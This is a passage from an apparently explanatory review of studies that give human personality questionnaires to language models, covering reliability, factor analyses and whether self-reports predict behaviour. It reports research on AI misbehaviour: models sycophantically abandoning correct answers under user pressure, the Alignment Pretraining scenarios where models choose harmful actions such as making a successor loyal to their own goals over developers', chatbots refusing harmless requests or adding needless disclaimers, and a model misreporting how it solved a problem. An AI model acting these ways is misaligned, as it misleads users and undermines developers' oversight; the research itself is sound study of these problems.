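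The MMPI's built-in checks for careless or contradictory answers worked on language models. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" to 96 per cent of the statements, and one check marked its profile as invalid. Another check detects contradictory answers, and the alphas of models that failed it were untrustworthy. But a model that plays a role coherently will also pass these checks, so they can only rule out bad profiles.

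Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, asked whether human-like dimensions would emerge without a questionnaire. They repeated a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. That study supported HEXACO, a personality model with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. In the new version, GPT-4 wrote 310 biographies, with occupations matched to the census for England and Wales, and then rated itself on the adjectives as each character.

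Three of the six dimensions the researchers found resembled honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, and had alphas of 0.91 to 0.97. The other three had no clear match, and their alphas were between −0.47 and −0.2. A negative alpha is odd for adjectives that the analysis grouped because they vary together. The researchers may not have reversed the adjectives at one end of these dimensions, in which case the dimensions are more coherent than they look. Dimensions resembling emotionality and conscientiousness appeared only when the researchers allowed a seventh dimension.

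The match with people is therefore partial and somewhat circular. GPT-4 put "personality facts" into the biographies before it rated the characters, so the dimensions partly reflect which traits it tends to write together. On seven adjectives, including "murderous" and "sadistic", all 310 characters gave the same answer, probably because of the model's safety training. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) describes a way to get more human-like variation by building each persona from an interview designed to bring out personality.

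### Factor analyses that did not match people

Alpha is calculated for one scale at a time, so it can't show whether the extraversion items correlate more strongly with each other than with the conscientiousness items. Factor analysis can, because it uses all the items together.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, first compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five test online. They reverse-scored the negatively keyed items and measured how much higher each respondent scored on the positive ones. For people, the difference averaged about zero. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, it was 1.5 points on a five-point scale. A model would get that difference if, before reversal, it averaged 4 on statements about being outgoing and 3.5 on statements about being reserved. GPT-4's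 difference was 0.6, higher than that of 89 per cent of people.

Each model then filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times under different personas. In people, the items form five blocks, one per trait, with positive and negative items at opposite ends. None of the models produced these blocks, and only GPT-4 showed a limited separation of positive from negative items. Dropping the personas and fixing the answer to the first item instead did not improve the structure. A hundred questionnaires is a small sample for 60 items, so some of the disorder may be noise.

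Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They used no personas and varied only the temperature. Every respondent took a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item test of dark traits such as cruelty and entitlement. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For each of the other two models, answers to different items on the dark-traits test had too little in common to suggest any underlying factor.

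For the HEXACO questionnaire, the researchers ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well the expected six factors reproduce the relationships in the data. The analysis produced impossible correlations (above 1) for GPT-3.5 Turbo and never reached a solution for GPT-4. An exploratory analysis, which doesn't assume the factors in advance, found factors in both models. But Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out that these factors depended more on whether an item was reverse-scored than on what it was about.

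The confirmatory analysis showed a poor fit for people too. One index of fit was only 0.75, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. However, the exploratory analysis of the human answers mostly grouped the right items together.

*Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports a similar problem with another Big Five questionnaire. Items were less closely tied to their own traits in model data than in human data, and the traits overlapped more with each other. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the same kind of failure in values questionnaires. It also cites a more promising result, in which researchers scored values from models' free writing and largely recovered the circular arrangement in Shalom Schwartz's theory, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. The rating format may therefore be part of the problem.

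### Treating each model as one respondent

To compare models, it makes sense to treat each model as a respondent. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, with one item per request and no persona. They summarized each questionnaire by the strongest pattern in its answers and looked for what the 45 summaries had in common. The first dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance and the second for 12.0 per cent. The first dimension correlated at above 0.9 with summaries of tests as different as empathy, mindfulness and the HEXACO traits.

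High scorers on this dimension, which the researchers call the "Pinocchio dimension", tended to agree with statements about feelings and bodily sensations and to give less socially desirable answers. To test this interpretation, the researchers had three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rate the content of 300 items. Items about inner life were positively related to the dimension and socially desirable items negatively. Together, the six properties the students rated explained 22.1 per cent of the differences between items, so most of what the dimension reflects is still unexplained.

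The method probably makes this dimension look stronger than it is, because it keeps only the strongest pattern in each questionnaire. If the same answering habit produces all of those patterns, the method will bring out that habit and discard weaker patterns that might match human traits. But Meyer and colleagues, using a different method, also found that response bias accounted for most of the variation between models on a Big Five questionnaire. Scores on the dimension also varied widely among a single company's models. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models.

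In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) also treated each model as an individual. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. When they reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as 150 people did. When they reversed the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 per cent of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B to 28 per cent of the racism items.

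The researchers had also predicted three relationships between the tests from theory and human studies, and they found all three. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, respect for authority with benevolent sexism (seeing women as pure but in need of protection) at 0.43, and concern for fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. These results are encouraging, but they are imprecise because there were only 17 respondents. With that sample, a correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to nearly 0.8. The tests also poorly predicted what the models did in realistic tasks. Jung and colleagues left out alpha and factor analysis because it is unclear what a proper sample of language models would be.

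### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Respondents | What differed between them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 prompt combinations per model | Biographies and wording | High alphas and agreement between tests in some models |
| Vasiliuk and colleagues | 100 personas, with and without added descriptions | Biographies and described problems | Scores follow the description |
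| Mercer and colleagues | 310 characters | Biographies written by GPT-4 | Three of six dimensions resemble those in people |
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 questionnaires per setting | Personas, or the first answer | No five-factor structure |
| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 runs per model | Temperature | Six-factor model fails |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | The models themselves | One dimension dominates |
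| Jung and colleagues | 17 models | The models themselves | Tests relate to each other as predicted |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies varied their respondents. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had alphas of 0.88 to 0.95 when its respondents had different biographies, but no usable factor structure when only the temperature changed. The questionnaires also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but there is no reason to expect a change in temperature to make a model more extraverted in one run than in another. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate a test on a single individual, and chose to treat each model as a population. Their results are a good reason not to compare a model's average score with a human average, but they don't show that models lack stable traits.

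The results also depend on which models are tested. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, every model without post-training failed the validity checks, and the larger post-trained models generally did best. Sühr and colleagues tested only three models, all from 2023 or earlier, so better models and larger samples might have produced a clearer structure.

The researchers also used different standards. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly checked whether total scores correlated as expected. They argued that conventional factor analysis was inappropriate because they had reused the same biographies many times, but they ran one as an exploration. In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, just over 72 per cent of the items were associated with the expected trait. In Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fewer than 45 per cent were, although its reliability was mostly excellent and its scores on the two Big Five questionnaires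 correlated at 0.80. Mixtral would therefore be acceptable if judged only on total scores, but not if its items had to group as they do in people.

The number of models that count as valid depends on the standard. Jung and colleagues count eight of the 18 models as reliable and valid, the same number that received favourable overall ratings. But those ratings also reflect how well a model could adopt a trait on request, and only five models met the 0.40 standard for keeping traits separate.

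Sühr and colleagues used a stricter standard called measurement invariance. A test has it if respondents with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a model and a person with the same extraversion score may differ in extraversion. Lin argues that researchers need to show invariance before comparing models' scores directly with people's, and may need to show it before comparing one model with another. Researchers who are only testing whether a model can play an extravert don't need to show it.

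The favourable results are therefore best read as evidence that large post-trained models have learned which answers go together in people and can apply this when playing a role. They are much weaker evidence that a Big Five score describes the assistant character, because the models were not answering as the assistant.

### Scales based on Jung and Maslow

The Big Five is the easiest case because its five clusters are fairly well established in people, so a factor analysis of a model's answers can be compared with them. If the items for Carl Jung's eight functions didn't form eight clusters in models, the models might lack the functions, or the items might not form eight clusters in people either. A researcher would have to test people first to tell which.

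The four MBTI scales are in a better position, since each matches one of the Big Five in people. But persona prompts could make a test of them circular. If a tester told a capable model to answer as each of the sixteen types, its answers would probably form four neat factors with high alphas. The types are the sixteen combinations of four letters, so the prompts would have put that structure into the data. Zai and colleagues' fictional characters are a less circular sample, because the prompts described them in ordinary adjectives. A factor analysis of those characters' answers could show whether the eight functions are distinct in the way models portray people.

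In the studies of people that Wahba and Bridwell reviewed, answers about needs within each of Maslow's five groups did not consistently correlate with one another. A model's total for "esteem needs" could therefore combine answers that don't correlate even in people.

Items about hunger, tiredness or loneliness describe the kind of bodily and emotional experience that high scorers on Plisiecki and colleagues' dimension tend to claim. One model could therefore score higher than another on both physiological needs and belonging because it is more likely to report feelings of any kind. Adding a few items about feelings unrelated to need, such as enjoying the smell of rain, would help to detect this. If the same models scored high on those items too, the questionnaire would be measuring how readily a model claims experiences, even if its scales were named after needs.

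## Whether a model's answers predict its behaviour

Prediction is a harder test than reliability or internal consistency because those only compare answers with other answers. A model that has learned how people describe themselves can do well on both. To predict behaviour, its answers must also match what it does when it isn't asked to describe itself. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) questioned the use of standard personality questionnaires on models because the answers may not reflect behaviour in real situations.

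### How well people's answers predict what they do

People's personality scores predict single acts poorly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceeds about 0.20. Stated intentions predict behaviour better. Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner pooled studies in 2001 and found a correlation of about 0.47 between intentions and behaviour.

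Suppose the flatmate agency wants to know which of two applicants will wash up more often. With a correlation of 0.20, choosing the one with the higher tidiness score would be right about 56 per cent of the time, if both measures follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.47, choosing the one who more strongly intends to wash up would be right about 66 per cent of the time.

Broad traits are poor predictors of a single act because the act also depends on circumstances. For example, a tidy person who is late for work may leave a dirty pan. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behaviour instead deals with one act in one setting. In this theory, people's intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have, and their intention then leads to the act.

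A Big Five score that predicted a model's specific acts at 0.20 would therefore be doing as well as it does in people.

### Broad traits and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* tested 12 post-trained models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which is the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. In separate conversations, they did four tasks adapted from psychology.

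In the risk task, a model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards added points, but a bad card took points away and ended the game. In the stereotyping task, it assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups. In the honesty task, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, which gave one score for overconfidence and another for inconsistency. In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma and then received the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

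The researchers used studies of people to predict how each trait should relate to each kind of behaviour. The table shows most of these predictions and the links that were statistically significant across all 12 models.

| Behaviour | More common in people high in | Less common in people high in | Significant links in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation | None |
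| Stereotyping | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation | Openness, as expected; self-regulation, with an effect that rounds to zero |
| Inconsistent confidence | Neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness | Agreeableness, as expected; neuroticism, the wrong way round |
| Overconfidence | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation | Self-regulation, as expected; conscientiousness, the wrong way round |
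| Sycophancy | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, self-regulation | Openness | Openness, as expected; neuroticism, the wrong way round; conscientiousness, with no clear prediction |

Across all the groups of models the researchers analysed, about 24 per cent of the links were significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from people, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, with 82 per cent of its links in the expected direction. However, if all 12 models were at chance, the probability of at least one doing this well would still be about one in four.

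The trait scores clearly failed to predict behaviour, but the way the researchers varied the models' answers made success unlikely. They ran each model 27 times with slightly different settings and checked whether small changes in its trait scores went with changes in its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues later used the same kind of settings and measured how well Big Five scores from one conversation matched those from a second. The correlations for the five traits were between 0.01 and 0.10, so nearly all the variation within a model was noise, which can't predict behaviour in a separate conversation. The result for individual models therefore leaves open whether a more agreeable model is more sycophantic than a less agreeable one.

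### Asking about a specific act

*The Personality Illusion* shares all seven of its authors with a study by Kocielnik and colleagues, which asked whether the Big Five had been the wrong instrument. The study tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same four tasks. Some runs used broad Big Five statements, such as ones about being a cautious person. Others used statements about the task itself, based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" for a card game.

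Each set of specific questions described one of two policies, which for the card game were avoiding losses and seeking gains. The model rated the statements and then did the task in the same conversation, without being told to act on its answers. The researchers scored how closely its behaviour fitted the policy in the questions, so a positive correlation means that models followed a policy more closely when they had endorsed it more strongly.

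The correlation between models' answers and their behaviour averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, close to the correlation between people's intentions and behaviour. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. Only three of 88 statistical tests were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

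The correlation varied widely between models, even between two from the same company. Over all four tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The comparison with people is also too generous, because the questions affected behaviour. Models turned over an average of 18.9 cards after questions about seeking gains and 8.1 after questions about avoiding losses. On the dilemmas, they almost never gave in to the user after questions about independent judgement, but did so 43 per cent of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain. For sycophancy and honesty, the results formed two clusters, one for each policy, with no smooth relationship between intention and behaviour. The correlations for these tasks therefore mostly reflect the difference between two sets of questions.

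### Moving the task to a new conversation

Unlike a person, who keeps their intentions after answering questions, a model has no record of its earlier answers in a new conversation. Those answers can predict its behaviour only if both depend on something that has stayed the same. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by asking the questions in one conversation and giving the task in another, with the same settings. The last column shows how well the behaviour itself matched between the two arrangements.

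| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, almost never gave in to the user just after answering questions about independent judgement. In a new conversation, they gave in 75 to 100 per cent of the time. A safety test that measured sycophancy in the same conversation as the questions about it would have made these models look far more independent than they were.

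Honesty held up better on average, but mainly because of three models. In separate conversations, the correlations for Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B were between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the other eight were 0.15 or below. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had done best in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

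The link for implicit bias remained, but in the opposite direction. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to how people can strengthen a bias by trying to suppress it. They suggest that post-training has changed what models say about bias more than it has changed their associations.

The way the researchers scored behaviour could explain the inverted link more simply. Suppose a model always gives the same stereotyped answers, but rates its intention to sort words without bias at 7 out of 7 and its intention to sort them quickly and intuitively at 3. Its answers fit the first policy badly and the second one well, so the stronger intention goes with the poorer fit, and the correlation is negative even though the behaviour never changed. The researchers found that the policy had little effect on the models' bias. When they instead used the raw bias scores to compare changes between the two policies,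 the correlation was only 0.16.

Under either explanation, a model can produce stereotypes even if it answers that it intends to avoid them, so asking it about bias is a poor substitute for measuring it.

### A disposition or a match with earlier text

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's answers and behaviour might agree. The first is that a stable tendency from training shapes both. For example, a model trained to admit uncertainty might describe itself as cautious and also give cautious confidence ratings. The second is priming, in which the questions and answers are still in the conversation and influence what the model writes next.

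Self-report is useful for predicting what a model does later with other users only if it reflects a stable tendency. Separating the questionnaire from the behavioural test prevents the questionnaire from priming the model's behaviour. For sycophancy, the models' self-reports stayed fairly consistent between shared and separate conversations, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour did not. Unstable answers therefore can't be the main explanation for the lost link between self-report and behaviour.

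Answering a personality questionnaire can prime a model and change its behaviour, even when the questions aren't about the task and the scores don't predict what the model will do. After the Big Five questionnaire, models turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9 without a questionnaire beforehand. They also changed their answers to the moral dilemmas 17 per cent of the time instead of 55.

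A correlation between self-report and behaviour is better evidence of a disposition if it persists when the two are measured separately, but it doesn't show where in the network the disposition comes from. The researchers conclude that self-report and behaviour share an upstream cause, although they examined only what the models wrote.

### Persona prompts change answers more than choices

*The Personality Illusion* tested whether assigning a persona changes a model's behaviour as well as its answers, using three styles of prompt to tell models to be agreeable or self-regulated. Self-reports changed strongly in the intended direction, but sycophancy did not change consistently with the agreeable persona, and risk-taking did not change significantly with the self-regulated one. The self-regulated persona also raised reported conscientiousness more than it raised reported self-regulation.

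Kocielnik and colleagues tested models with 30 short character descriptions, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The descriptions made self-reports much more repeatable, with the correlation between conversations rising from 0.01 to 0.61 for openness. But no model gained a clear link between its answers and its behaviour in separate conversations, and the average link for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

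This second result is weaker evidence against personas than it seems, because most of the descriptions give no reason to expect more or less sycophancy. A discus thrower, for example, could be stubborn or easily persuaded. The agreeable persona is a fairer test because agreeableness should affect sycophancy.

Personas can strongly affect a chatbot's manner. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a conversation with an agreeable chatbot or a disagreeable one and rated the chatbot on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. On average, they rated the agreeable chatbot 5.00 for agreeableness and the disagreeable one 2.38. They also judged the agreeable chatbot more conscientious, emotionally stable and intelligent, so its pleasant manner may have improved their overall opinion of it.

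Both results could be right, because sounding warm is different from changing an answer under pressure. The strongest evidence for self-report also comes from text that a model writes in a role. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that earlier studies, including the one by Serapio-García and colleagues, found high correlations between self-reports and generated text when both came from the same persona, but they warn against generalizing from those results to behaviour that depends heavily on context. A game designer may need to know only how a character will sound, whereas a company testing how a chatbot responds to a mistaken customer needs to know whether it will change its answer.

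### Comparing chatbots with people as judges

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could still help someone choose between models, because differences in average scores may correlate with differences in average behaviour. Their evidence is thin. Across 11 models, two of the eight links between a Big Five trait and a task were significant. Models that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks, as the theory predicts, but those that scored higher on openness showed more bias, the opposite of the prediction.

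Another check is to ask people who talk to a chatbot how they perceive its personality. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots with different personalities to study whether questionnaires are a valid way to measure the personality a designer has given a chatbot. According to a summary by Kocielnik and colleagues, the chatbots' self-reports diverged from the personality people perceived in conversation. If the aim is to make a chatbot seem friendly to its users, their perception is the better measure.

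A remaining defence of self-report is that questionnaires made for people cover the wrong things for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered the items 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors, with alphas of at least 0.93, so this questionnaire had the internal structure that many human tests lack when given to models.

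Contreras then had 151 people and a group of language models rate 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended writing. The human and model raters agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. After correcting for unreliable ratings, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was near zero for four of the five factors and 0.40 for the fifth, verbosity.

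This is stronger evidence than the Big Five results alone, because the questions suited chatbots and the scores were reliable. It also shows a danger in using models as judges. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's ratings at only 0.18. Researchers who used only model judges could have concluded that the self-reports were valid.

### What this means for types and needs

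No study appears to have tested whether a model's Myers–Briggs type, its scores on Jung's functions or its score on a scale of Maslow's needs predicts its behaviour, so applying the findings above to these measures is an inference.

The inference from Big Five scores to types is fairly strong, because each letter is roughly a Big Five score reduced to one of two values. If a model's agreeableness score doesn't predict an act, its T or F is unlikely to do better. In *The Personality Illusion*, higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models and less in the small ones, so someone who chose an ENTJ model over an ENFJ one to get less flattery couldn't be sure of even the direction of the effect.

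A model's type might still predict its writing style. Contreras's result for verbosity suggests that models can describe some obvious features of their writing, and a type could capture a few of these. To test this, researchers could get each model's type from several questionnaires and have people who don't know the types rate the model's ordinary replies. The types would need to predict those ratings better than the Big Five scores do.

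Predicting behaviour from need scores would be harder, because a score for belonging should indicate how a model responds when it loses contact with others. A general statement about valuing friendship is too broad to predict that response. A tester could instead ask the model whether it intends to contact another agent again if that agent stops replying, and then stop the replies in a separate conversation. Nahum and colleagues found that motivation ratings for specific tasks matched later choices between them, which gives some reason to think narrow questions would work better. Even a successful prediction would show only that the model can forecast its own behaviour, which it could do without having a need.

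Self-report appeals mainly because it is cheap, but testing behaviour can be cheap too. In their main experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues sent about 103,000 requests to models, including those for all four behavioural tasks, at a total cost of about $200. If a company wants to know whether a chatbot will give in to a mistaken customer, testing that directly makes more sense than asking the chatbot for its personality type.

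## Where a model's answers come from

If a model's questionnaire answers poorly predict its behavior, they must come largely from something other than a stable disposition. The four main candidates are the text the model learned from, the assistant character it acquired in post-training, the role given in the prompt, and answering habits that don't depend on an item's content.

Suppose a model rates the statement "I need to feel that I belong" 4 out of 5. Its training text includes writing by many people who would agree, as well as summaries of Maslow that call belonging a universal need. The assistant character may also be warm enough to agree. A prompt that casts the model as a lonely teenager would probably raise the rating. The rating could also come from a tendency to answer 4 to nearly every statement.

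| Source of the answers | What should change them | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Adding or removing text on the subject before post-training | Rewording items without changing what they are about |
| Assistant character | Post-training | Rewording items or changing the answer format |
| Role in the prompt | Assigning a different role | Repeating the test in the same role |
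| Answering habits | Reordering the options or reversing an item's meaning | Replacing the item with one on another subject |

All four sources can operate at once. A researcher can prompt a model to answer as a right-wing voter, but the model's portrayal of such voters comes from its training text. Post-training affects how readily it takes on the role, and a tendency to choose high numbers can raise every score. Researchers therefore have to vary one source at a time and see how much the answers change.

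### Changing the training text

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on different text. One learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and had it choose between an acceptable and a harmful action. In one scenario, it could make its successor loyal to its own goals instead of its developers'.

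| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

This is strong evidence that text about AI can shape how a model answers as an AI. Some of the effect survived identical post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the harmful choice in 34 per cent of cases, and the one with good examples did so in 9 per cent. But the model with bad examples did so in 21 per cent, less often than the one with ordinary text, so what a model learns early doesn't carry over unchanged to the assistant.

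The added documents made little difference to Big Five scores measured before post-training, although the good examples lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy. General personality scores probably depend more on the far larger amount of text about people. An equivalent experiment for Maslow would remove all discussion of his hierarchy from the training text. If the model still put food before esteem, it couldn't have learned the order from textbook summaries, though it could have learned it from stories about hungry people.

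Training text also teaches models what questionnaire items are about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which trait or value each item measured. On a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.05 on realistic replies to users' questions, which the researchers had linked to traits and values using people's ratings.

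The researchers then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "worries a lot" became "lies awake replaying tomorrow's appointments and what could go wrong with each". On average across eight models, the trait an item belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's answers with the original wording and 24 per cent with the new wording. Much of the models' consistency therefore seems to come from recognizing the trait. More specific items might make people less consistent too, and giving people both versions would help to check this.

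Models can learn incorrect explanations of themselves. According to Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?*, Claude said it had solved an equation using the textbook method, but this did not match what researchers found in the network. A model asked why it values friendship could likewise give the usual human reasons.

### Before and after post-training

A base model is the network before post-training. It shares its original training text with its post-trained version, so any difference between the two comes from the later training. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the smallest post-trained Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, gave more reliable and valid personality profiles than the 70-billion-parameter base model, even though the base model is ten times larger.

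*The Personality Illusion* compared six small base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained models reported more openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism, and all their scores except agreeableness varied less between runs. The paper says openness was about 1.5 standard deviations higher, but this is a misreading of a regression coefficient. The regression used trait scores to predict whether a model was post-trained, and the coefficient means that each extra standard deviation of openness multiplied the odds that a model was post-trained by about 4.4.

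The results could reflect a new character or a new habit of giving flattering answers. A base model that chose numbers at random would average 3 on every trait, and its answers would vary a lot. If post-training taught it only to prefer flattering answers, its openness and agreeableness scores would rise, its neuroticism score would fall and its answers would vary less.

After post-training, models that reported more self-regulation also reported less neuroticism and more of the other four Big Five traits. The researchers compare this pattern to human personality. It could also arise if some models or prompts produced more flattering answers than others.

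Song and colleagues provide a better test, because they compared questionnaire answers with preferences for particular replies in four pairs of base and post-trained models. Base models can't reliably fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers gave both versions the same plain prompt and compared the probabilities of the numbered options. They also measured the probability each model assigned to five possible replies to each of 104 real questions and dilemmas.

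After post-training, scores for agreeableness and two caring values, benevolence and universalism, rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. Preference for replies that expressed the same qualities rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, and the average change was zero. Post-training therefore made the models describe themselves as kinder without consistently making kinder replies more likely.

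Part of the rise in the caring values could come from a habit of choosing higher numbers, because the values questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items. Agreeableness also rose in all four pairs, by an average of 0.56 points, but a habit of choosing higher numbers is less likely to explain that rise because four of the nine agreeableness items are reverse-keyed.

Post-training changed reply preferences in similar ways across the four pairs. The average similarity over all ten measured values was 0.78, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Within each pair, these changes had almost no relation to the changes in questionnaire answers (−0.10 on average). This suggests that post-training gives models a common character that questionnaires measure poorly.

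*MTI* (2026) measures temperament from behaviour alone, using about 193 runs per model. Post-training changed three of the four scores by 0.40 to 0.50, but sociability by only 0.02. If the result holds in other model families, which the paper leaves open, a developer who wants a sociable assistant might need to choose a different base model.

### Habits that look like traits

Some post-trained models choose the middle option to avoid describing themselves. In *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with no assigned personality averaged 3.0 on four of the Big Five traits and 3.1 on openness. A model that answered 3 to almost every question would get the same scores, though a psychologist could read them as an average personality.

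The same pattern appeared in an informal online test of five commercial models with a 40-item questionnaire about analytical and intuitive thinking. OpenAI's o3 answered 3 to every item. This put it at about the 18th percentile for analytical thinking relative to 399 college students, although those answers contained no claim about how it thinks. Claude Opus 4.5 was at about the 91st percentile and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 36th.

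The write-up attributes these differences to each company's alignment training, the part of post-training intended to make a model helpful and safe. That is plausible, especially for o3's refusal to take a position, but the test can't show it. The test covered only five models, each from a different developer, and they also differed in size and training text. It included no base models. Post-training can produce habits, so finding a habit doesn't rule out the assistant character as its source.

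### Roles and stereotypes

Song and colleagues also gave seven models short demographic roles, such as a man, a person over 80 or a left-wing voter. They compared the resulting changes in values with differences among 37,398 people in the European Social Survey. On a 40-item values questionnaire, the models' answers moved in the same direction as people's in 62 of 80 comparisons. The models' preferences among realistic replies matched the direction of people's in 40 of 80, the number expected by chance.

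A right-wing role moved the models' answers in the right direction but too far. It lowered their average score for universalism, which includes concern for equality and nature, by 2.47 points on a six-point scale, while right-wing respondents in the survey were only 0.12 points below the average. The role determined which group the models described, but the exaggeration looks like a stereotype learned from text. A model told to answer as an INTJ could similarly produce a caricature of one.

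### Finding the assistant character inside the network

Questionnaires can't easily distinguish a model that has a character from one that has only learned to describe one, so some researchers look for traits in the network's activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, cite this work as evidence that such directions can control a model's traits and that post-training can shift a model along them, often in unexpected ways. This evidence goes further than finding a direction for a Jungian function because it connects the direction to the character a model acquires in training.

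Lu and colleagues used similar methods to find where the assistant lies among other characters. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main differences between them. In all three models, the largest difference ran from roles like bard and ghost to roles like reviewer and consultant. When the models answered without a role, their activations were close to the consultant end.

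The researchers then defined an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the assistant. Pushing a model away from the assistant end of this axis made it more likely to take on another identity.

A similar axis exists in base models, where steering along it mainly encourages helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. This supports the explanation that the training text supplies a range of characters and post-training selects part of that range. The main differences between roles were also almost the same in the base Gemma model as in its post-trained version. This is weaker evidence, because the base model was processing answers that the post-trained model had written.

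Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant character. Models stayed close to it in conversations about coding or practical tasks. They moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked them to reflect on their own workings. The researchers who treated chatbots as therapy clients used both these kinds of prompt, so their results may describe a model that had moved away from its usual character.

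Researchers could use the axis to check whether a model stays near the assistant end throughout a personality test, though the axis doesn't show that a model feels anything. If the model moves away from that end, its score shouldn't count as a description of the assistant.

### What developers ask for

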